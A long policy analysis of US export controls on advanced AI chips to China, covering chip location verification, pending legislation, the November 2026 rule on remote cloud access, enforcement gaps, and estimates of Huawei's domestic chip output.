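Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip registered in southern Malaysia replies in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 400 kilometers, which rules out China. A reply from Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can delay the reply from a chip that is where it is registered, but a reply from a distant chip can't arrive faster than the signal can travel.

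The method locates a chip only to a rough area, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but would be less useful in Vietnam, near the Chinese border. It also depends on the secret key staying inside the right chip. A chip that stops replying may be in China, broken or disconnected, so someone still has to investigate.

Nvidia has not publicly confirmed that its chips could do this. But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored a chip-tracking bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could carry out the bill's measures. They put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Both statements could be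 true, since building such a feature for ordinary customers is much easier than protecting it against a government that controls the place where the chip is running.

Aarne and Petrie write that commercial security may not be enough for this, because chip companies hurry to release new products and design their protections against ordinary commercial threats, and their customers can rarely judge how good those protections are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends making chips that reveal tampering instead of chips that nobody can tamper with, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. But a broken seal is useful only if an inspector sees it, which is unlikely once the chip is in China.

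The same review rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to practical use. Cloud companies can already see from their billing records how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Software can recognize AI training from a cluster's electricity use and network traffic. It was right 95 percent of the time in tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it on users who are trying to disguise their work. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large data center, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the weather.

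Methods that would control what a chip does are much further away. An H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and the chip's own control software can access them. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, which would then take about 4 more years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, such meters would become common between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then China may depend much less on American chips.

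### The bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make sure that advanced chips have some way of revealing whether they have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 that lets the Commerce Department choose the method. Signals that verify location are one option, but inspections or statements from the companies themselves would also satisfy the bill. The department would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable."

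This flexibility makes the requirement easier to meet but could also weaken it. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. The objection is sound, because an owner who knows when inspectors will come can prepare. A company's own statement would be weaker still, since prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants used false documents.

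Congress has now taken up chip tracking as part of the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. House leaders released the text on December 8, 2026, and the House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The Senate would then have to pass it and President Trump would have to sign it. The bill includes these chip provisions:

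- **Tracking.** Businesses would have new duties to keep track of their chips.
- **Sales.** Congress would gain power over exports of advanced chips, and Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.
- **Remote access.** The Commerce Department would have to require licenses for remote access to AI chips.
- **Chipmaking equipment.** The MATCH Act would press allies to sell China fewer of the machines used to make chips. McGuire says lawmakers softened it but that it would still ban several important tools.

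The administration has never licensed Blackwell chips for China, so the ban would not reduce what Chinese companies can now buy legally. It would stop the administration from licensing those chips during the 18 months. H200 sales would remain subject to case-by-case review, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

These measures gained support after it emerged that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China denies. The attorney general said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. After questioning Huang in private, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee spoke of "willful blindness" to national security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national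 security risks* (2026). Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, have promised more hearings, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang heads to Congress as spy scandal raises security questions* (2026).

### Cost, privacy and trust

Location checks would add some expense for every lawful customer to catch a small number of smugglers. The chip itself is probably not the main cost, since even the on-chip meters in one proposed design would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. More of the money would go to running the trusted servers, keeping the register up to date and investigating false alarms. If 1 percent of a million lawfully held chips failed to reply in a given month, someone would have to investigate 10,000 cases.

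Privacy is a more serious concern for governments and companies that don't want Washington to know where they do their computing. A timed signal reveals a chip's approximate region and whether it is online, but not the data it is processing. A register of owners and serial numbers would reveal much more, including how fast a company was expanding. Congress could limit what the government learns by letting the manufacturer hold the records and report only chips that seem to be in the wrong country.

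Critics also worry that customers will see a tracking feature as a step toward remote control. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 about two months after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. A buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip only reports its location and cannot be switched off remotely. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest publishing the security design and letting experts from several countries review it.

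Such a review would probably not persuade Beijing, which has its own reasons for favoring domestic chips. Persuading lawful buyers in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf matters more, because they could turn to Huawei if they came to distrust Nvidia. Huawei has few chips to offer them for now, so Washington can probably introduce location checks at less commercial risk today than once Chinese chips become plentiful.

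## Can China's rented access to American chips be cut off?

Washington can probably stop Chinese companies from renting large blocks of American chips in other countries. A big data center is hard to hide, and its owner usually wants to buy more chips. Small rentals spread over many sites will be harder to stop. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States.

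### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

Until November 2026, export rules restricted who could own an advanced chip and where it could go, but not who could use it over a network. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent could import Nvidia's Blackwell chips and install them in Malaysia. A Chinese developer could then train a model on them remotely and download the weights. In 2014, BIS reaffirmed its 2009 advice that supplying computing power in this way was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

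Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could rent too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dealt only with acquiring chips. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a US license to buy a Blackwell chip, but not to rent thousands of them from another company in Malaysia.

Some of these rentals were large. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip, to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institution. In 8-bit calculations, those chips are about as fast as 34,000 H100s. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance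 trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. Malaysia became especially important. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes Malaysia's giant data centers as a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies and says this was mostly "a system the US government chose."

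Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States, though less is known about how often they did. Tan thinks they preferred other countries because they knew American intelligence agencies could collect information more easily inside the United States.

### How much computing power is open to rental

In May 2026, Cassia King estimated the size of this market in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud*. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had sold or deployed from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services left about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that the leading American AI labs use left 11 million, and sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers reduced this to about 9 million.

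This is an upper limit on what China could rent, and the true amount is probably far lower. King's lower figure of 670,000, based on rentals that journalists and researchers have reported, is only about 7 percent of the 9 million. Yet it would increase China's computing power by more than 60 percent, because Chinese companies own so little. That percentage implies that they own about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so renting 2 percent of the available capacity would add about 16 percent to China's total, and renting 10 percent about 80 percent.

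The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Epoch AI's figures for who bought the chips are roughly right.
- Operators need three to six months to test new chips. King therefore counted the labs' data centers that opened as late as May 2026 when subtracting their share of chips sold by the end of 2025.
- The remaining chips are available to outside customers. This probably makes the upper figure too high, since Epoch AI points out that the big cloud companies rent out only part of their compute.
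- The reports behind the lower figure are accurate. If journalists have missed large rentals, it is too low.

ChinaTalk's simulation put rentals at about 1 million H100-equivalents, which King considers similar. The share has probably grown without new restrictions. An October 2026 Institute for Progress study found that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to the Associated Press report *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

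### The proposal to rent instead of sell

Some American analysts thought renting chips to China was better policy than selling them. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), a commentary also published by CNAS, argued that that August's H20 revenue deal gave up leverage for little benefit. A chip sold to China goes into a data center whose users are unknown, but a cloud company keeps the chips it rents out and can close a customer's account.

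The commentary adds that cloud companies could check whether a customer had links to the Chinese military, and that customers would find it harder to pass their access to others. American companies would earn money twice, when Nvidia sold the chips to a cloud company and when the cloud company rented them out. Washington could also bargain each time a rental contract came up for renewal, whereas a buyer replaces its chips only every three to four years.

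Chinese companies rented much of their capacity from foreign operators, over which Washington has less control than it has over Amazon or Microsoft. Their rental contracts last five to seven years, whereas companies buy new chips every three or four, so renewals would give Washington fewer chances to bargain than chip sales would. Washington could still cut off a customer mid-contract, but the operator would lose years of expected income and might sue or ask its own government for help.

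Monitoring is also weaker in practice than the proposal assumes. Cloud companies have the technical means to monitor what their customers compute, but generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan suggests that this could show Washington how China's AI is progressing, but leaves open how valuable it would be. Chinese companies with the most to hide could avoid this surveillance by using non-American operators.

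Others object to the rentals even if Washington can watch them. A model trained on rented chips is as useful to a Chinese company, or to the Chinese military, as one trained on chips it owns, and the company can keep the model after the rental ends. The chips available through the cloud are the same kind the Pentagon uses in its work on automated targeting. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman behind the main bill on remote access, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in export controls. Supporters of restrictions also worry that Chinese AI developers could use American chips to catch up with their American competitors sooner and then win customers around the world.

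The case for renting chips to Chinese companies is much stronger if the operator is American and the data center is in the United States. Washington could then obtain records by court order and end the service within hours. But Chinese companies would know this, and would probably keep their most important work elsewhere as long as they had a choice.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS issued the rule on November 16, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for a technical export rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen another agency write one for BIS.

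Under the rule's main provision, an end-use test, a company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. In export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding questions. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers both direct and indirect access, so renting through a middleman also counts. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial.

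A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that export rules use for a chip's speed. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 45 times the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would come to about seven times the limit if they were all B200s.

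A small Chinese lab could still train a useful model without crossing the threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, released in December 2024, on H800s, which are as fast as H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. Running continuously, 760 chips would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, to do the same training. Companies now use far more compute for their leading models.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large service among several connected buildings. The rule is less clear about a data center with many small Chinese customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Ten customers with 100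 H100s each would exceed the limit together but not separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up compute to be among the main subjects of public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese, and so does a German company's subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai. The rule treats companies from other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a security threat. This exemption could help ByteDance keep its video feeds running, but an operator would have to make sure the customer did not also use the chips to train a language model.

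The test continues to apply after delivery. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use requires a license. The requirement also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Data centers that were already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions."

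The second part of the rule covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sellers need a license to send advanced chips there, whoever the final customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the monthly reports on the shipments are in order, but the end-use test still applies to them. Amazon could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia for its own use without a license, but would need one if it planned to rent a large part of the center to Tencent. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. Japan is not on it, so only the end-use test covers chips sent there for a contract like Tencent's.

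### The dispute over legal authority

BIS placed a condition on the chip's export and required another license if the chip's use later changed. It did not declare that renting out a chip is an export, so its lawyers can argue that BIS is still regulating goods, which Congress clearly allowed it to do. Tan wrote in May, before the rule existed, that BIS could already restrict foreign data centers through conditions on chip exports but had chosen not to.

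The argument is weaker for chips that were already abroad. An operator in Malaysia may have bought them lawfully and rented them to a Chinese company while BIS's published advice allowed this. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies affected by the rule, calls BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable." BIS's main threat to such operators is to restrict what they can buy in future, which works well against a company that is still expanding. But an operator that has all the chips it needs could keep its Chinese customers and accept the consequences, at least until its equipment wears out.

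The rule largely does not cover data centers inside the United States. When an American cloud company buys chips from Nvidia and installs them in Texas, there is no export to license, and the same applies to the American subsidiary of a foreign company. Nanos and colleagues noted in December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Restricting their access to data centers in other countries could push them to do so. This would be close to what RAND proposed, with the chips on American soil and under American law, although BIS gave no sign that it intended this.

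The Remote Access Security Act would cover both routes by adding remote access to the legal definition of an export. BIS could then require licenses for rentals as it does for shipments, and seek civil and criminal penalties against companies in the United States or abroad. If BIS used this power, cloud providers would have to check that their customers were unrestricted or licensed. The House passed a version in 2024 as part of a package of bills on China, but it stalled in the Senate. A revised version had passed the House by May 2026 and was still pending in early December. Industry groups and some foreign governments oppose giving BIS such broad authority over a service that crosses many borders.

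Congress may instead settle the matter through the annual defense bill. If the bill's licensing requirement for remote access becomes law, BIS will have a much firmer basis for its rule than its own reading of what counts as a change of use.

### The first weeks of the rule

Chinese companies responded within days. Alibaba said on November 19 that the rule could affect some of its overseas data center plans and that it was still assessing the consequences. The company had just raised its quarterly capital spending by 60 percent, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), much of it for AI. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of Tencent's next models, Chan reported.

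Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centers, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November. Companies that want the rule softened have a reason to emphasize the damage, but Lau's admission is more convincing because Tencent also has a reason to reassure its shareholders.

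Sellers have reportedly gone further than the law requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. According to that report, sellers told neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers. Nvidia had earlier set the limit at half of a customer's chips. A complete refusal is easier to apply than a threshold and protects the seller if a customer later breaks the rule, but Chinese companies may lose small rentals that BIS never meant to restrict.

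The effects soon reached the companies that build and finance data centers. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

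If all that business were priced like Tencent's contract, it would represent about 157,000 B200s, or more than 350,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what ChinaTalk estimates China was renting. The comparison is very rough, since much of the $12.58 billion may be for capacity not yet built, and a delayed contract may still go ahead once BIS grants a license. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and has not published its method for the count.

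The chips remain available to other customers. Thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally intended for data centers serving Chinese companies. Asian operators have started looking for American customers, and the price of renting a B300 has fallen by about 7 percent in a month. A cutoff therefore makes computing slightly cheaper for everyone else. It also gives smugglers an opportunity, because many chips reach the market at once and their owners are under pressure to find buyers.

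SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may move training back to China and use foreign data centers for inference. The threshold would favor this split, because inference is easier than training to spread over many small sites. But to train in China, the labs would need more advanced chips there than they can now lawfully import, and they could not easily fill the gap with Huawei's chips.

### What enforcement needs

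An operator has to know who its customers really are. A Chinese company can rent through a shell company in Singapore and use a virtual private network to hide where its engineers are. BIS expects data centers to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but it has not given them a common source of verified information. The Department of Commerce's earlier *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (KYC stands for "know your customer," a term from banking) would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers. It would have defined a company's beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25 percent of it.

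A shareholding test alone is easy to avoid. Five investors who each own 20 percent of a company would all fall below the limit, so the operator would also need to find out who makes the decisions. Companies could also avoid the November rule's headquarters test. A start-up with Chinese founders, engineers and investors could move its headquarters to Singapore and might no longer count as Chinese, even if its work continued in Beijing. BIS could treat the move as a warning sign, but an operator would struggle to judge whether the move was genuine.

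Regulators also need to combine information from many operators. Suppose a Chinese lab uses shell companies to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each rental comes to about 11 million TPP, below the threshold, but together they give the lab 7,000 H100s. None of the operators can see the total. BIS could see it only if all ten reported their customers, even those below the threshold, and BIS could trace the shell companies to the lab. The rule's provision on linked data centers would help only if someone discovered that the lab was using the sites as one system.

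To evade the threshold this way, the lab would have to coordinate its work over ordinary internet connections and pay ten separate operators. This is a small burden for inference and a larger one for training, although a lab could still use separate sites for experiments that do not need to exchange data. The threshold is therefore better suited to stopping the largest training runs than to reducing the total compute that Chinese companies rent.

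ChinaTalk argues for customer checks even if Washington does not want to stop the rentals, since otherwise it cannot know how China uses the compute. Tan recommends starting with companies on the Entity List and requiring audits only when a customer's use exceeds a threshold. This would put less strain on BIS, which congressional auditors have found is already struggling to enforce the hardware controls. It would also spare operators from investigating every customer who rents a few chips to stream video. The drawback is that a lab could avoid audits by splitting its use among ten shell companies, each below the threshold.

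Most of the evidence is in other countries. A Malaysian data center keeps its contracts, billing records and access logs in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government decides whether American officials may see them. These governments also stand to lose money and investment. Tan cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

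Washington has given foreign governments and data center operators reasons to cooperate. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. It can also put individual companies on the Entity List. These threats are credible while nearly every operator wants Nvidia's chips. They would weaken if China began exporting good chips in large numbers, because operators could then serve their Chinese customers on Chinese hardware and ignore BIS.

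### Does a cutoff use up the leverage?

Rented compute gave Washington an unusually strong threat because customers lose their capacity as soon as they are cut off. Tan says the administration can use a cutoff "only once." By this argument, Washington should have saved it for a crisis or for when Chinese AI became more threatening. Meanwhile, Tencent and Alibaba would have kept planning around chips that Washington could cut off.

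Waiting also had drawbacks. Every month of access helped Chinese labs train better models, which they would keep after a cutoff. The threat was useful only if Washington was prepared to carry it out and Beijing believed it. Foreign operators with long contracts would have had more to lose as each year passed, so their governments might have resisted a later cutoff more strongly.

Tan also argues that acting early increases Washington's leverage. While Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia, they had less reason to want the slower H200s that Washington was offering to sell them. Closing the rental route makes permission to buy chips more valuable, and Washington can now offer Beijing both chip sales and rental licenses in exchange for what it wants. Whether this works depends on Beijing, which held back most of the H200s while its companies could still rent better chips.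 It has not had to decide whether to do the same when they can't.

BIS has presented the rule as closing a route around existing restrictions, and has not named any concession that would reopen that route. That fits a policy of denying China computing power better than one of using access to bargain. But case-by-case review would allow either policy. BIS could approve rentals for a year at a time, which would give Washington the regular renewals that RAND wanted and that the long private contracts did not provide. If it refuses nearly every application, Chinese companies will have no access to protect, and so no reason to change their behavior to keep it.

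The sellers' refusal to supply anyone with Chinese customers makes the bargaining approach harder. A license is of little use to a Malaysian operator if no one will sell it chips, so Washington would have to persuade sellers and banks that the business was safe again. Chinese companies would be reluctant to depend on licenses that Washington might withdraw after a scandal or summit.

Lau has told Tencent's investors that all Chinese companies will have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. But James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, says Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Washington will have leverage for as long as Chinese factories cannot make comparable ones.

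## Can China make enough AI chips of its own?

China makes many AI chips, but it probably won't make enough before 2030 to meet its own demand or come close to American output. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the part in shortest supply. China is rapidly expanding HBM production, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so more memory would close only a small part of the gap.

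### What holds production back

Huawei designs its own chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures most of them. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet machines. These have to print a single layer in several passes to draw finer patterns, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030, because China is unlikely to have EUV machines of its own before then.

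The Dutch ban on selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China is the main control on this stage, but China can still get older machines. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that ASML could sell China a deep ultraviolet machine capable of making seven-nanometer-generation chips, even for use in some of SMIC's factories.

American rules also forbid TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Huawei evaded the rules by ordering through intermediaries, and obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing. SemiAnalysis says this stock kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025, and expected it to run out by mid-2026.

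A factory also has to throw away the dies that don't work. The proportion that do is called the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimeter phone chip has a yield of 70 percent, while an 800-square-millimeter AI die with the same density of defects would have a yield of 12 percent. At that density, the yield would be about 18 percent for the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, and 35 percent for the smaller dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. These hypothetical yields show why Huawei would choose smaller dies even though the 950 has a lower total processing performance than the 910C. In July 2025, Epoch AI wrote that SMIC's reported yields for seven-nanometer chips were below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent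 at TSMC. Controls on chipmaking equipment keep SMIC's yields down by forcing it to use less suitable machines.

Memory limits China's AI chip production more than processors do. On December 2, 2024, the United States announced controls on all but older kinds of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and gave sellers until the end of the month to comply. By SemiAnalysis' count, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in those few weeks. China obtained 13 million foreign stacks in total, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining stacks in 2026.

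China's main hope of replacing foreign suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), based on unnamed sources, says that only 20 to 30 percent of the company's advanced HBM3E memory meets specifications. SK Hynix achieves about 70 percent. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT is starting production anyway because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere. Several of these designers have raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rise. The US restricts some of the tools CXMT needs, but the company bought years' worth of equipment in 2024. As of September 2025, it was not on the US Entity List.

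China is stronger in packaging. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done this work for foreign chipmakers for decades, and few controls apply to the machines that bond silicon together. Packaging could still limit output, because Huawei plans to put more silicon into each chip. A package with more parts is more likely to fail, and each failure wastes a larger number of expensive components.

Huawei's chips also need software. DeepSeek's delayed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. No export control applies to CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, and the restrictions on Nvidia's sales probably bring it more users.

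Washington restricts the software used to design advanced chips. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports that Huawei has linked programs from several Chinese developers into a working set and tested it on an actual chip. This suggests that the software restrictions may become less effective, although one project doesn't prove that the tools can handle a leading AI processor.

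### Huawei's 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It reached this figure by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and which chips could use it.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 |
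| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16 percent of the chips therefore use Chinese HBM. The figures for smuggled memory are especially uncertain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

By 8-bit speed, an Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100 and a 910C about three-quarters:

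(1,070,000 × 0.51) + (430,000 × 0.76) ≈ 870,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI itself expects Huawei's output to equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, and Nvidia's to equal 23 million. It forecasts that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, each worth nearly four H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei's output would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Nvidia's better software lets customers use more of a chip's rated speed.

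Some earlier forecasts underestimated how many chips Huawei could make. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected it to produce fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. The firm also expected CXMT to make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which was nearly right. Huawei made up the shortfall in HBM partly by designing the 950PR to work without it.

In December 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar conclusion about the gap. McGuire, the former Biden official who wrote it, is now at the Council on Foreign Relations and supports the controls. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and called these assumptions very aggressive. Epoch AI has since arrived at the same figure for 2025. But even with four million chips in 2027, Huawei's computing output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025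 to 2 percent, because Nvidia is also making more and better chips.

### Why more memory would not close the gap by 2028

For 2028, Epoch AI considers what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It assumes that CXMT will more than triple the production capacity it devotes to HBM between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and that Huawei will get 65 percent of the output. Nvidia's lead then depends on how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power it builds around each gigabyte:

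Nvidia's lead = (lead in usable memory) × (lead in compute per gigabyte)

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In this case Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output, up from 0.5 percent in 2026. The earlier figure of 4 percent for 2026 is higher because it includes chips with foreign HBM and chips without HBM. Memory would limit Huawei much less, but Nvidia's additional advantage from each gigabyte would be more than three times as large as in 2026 because of denser transistors and larger packages.

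Smuggling HBM could raise Huawei's output considerably but would still leave it far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, it would have eleven times as much memory and could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. SMIC would also have to produce eleven times as many processors to go with the memory. Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible, since the HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte, a price it considers very conservative.

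The 1 percent figure leaves out chips with slower memory. If Huawei made another 750,000 chips like the 950PR in 2028, they would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents and raise its output to roughly 1.4 percent of Nvidia's. Estimates this far ahead are uncertain, partly because Nvidia has not decided how much memory its 2028 chips will have. But even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much compute.

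Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. On that measure, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would grow from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. This comparison is more relevant to inference, because bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate an answer. Huawei may even match Nvidia on bandwidth per dollar, since the Ascend 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and Epoch AI assumes it will cost about half as much.

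China could also have far more compute by 2030 without matching the United States. In an optimistic scenario, Chinese factories would devote 18 times as much capacity to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would have made about 100 million in 2028. But Huawei's 2030 output alone would be four to six times the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025, including chips they smuggled or rented.

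### Larger clusters, custom memory and stacked logic

Huawei makes up for weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that they can all exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link up to 8,192. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers. The company says its largest clusters can support a million processors.

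In a system of 8,192 chips, data moving between distant chips travels over connections that many others share, so the system works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbors. Many large AI models are divided into parts called experts, and only a few of them handle each piece of text. Huawei can spread these experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and computes less. The messages between the chips are mostly very small, which suits Huawei's network. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but says there is too little evidence from real use to conclude that these systems make up for weaker chips.

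Building larger systems also doesn't increase the number of chips. All the Ascend 950s Huawei makes in 2026 would fill about 130 full-size SuperPoDs.

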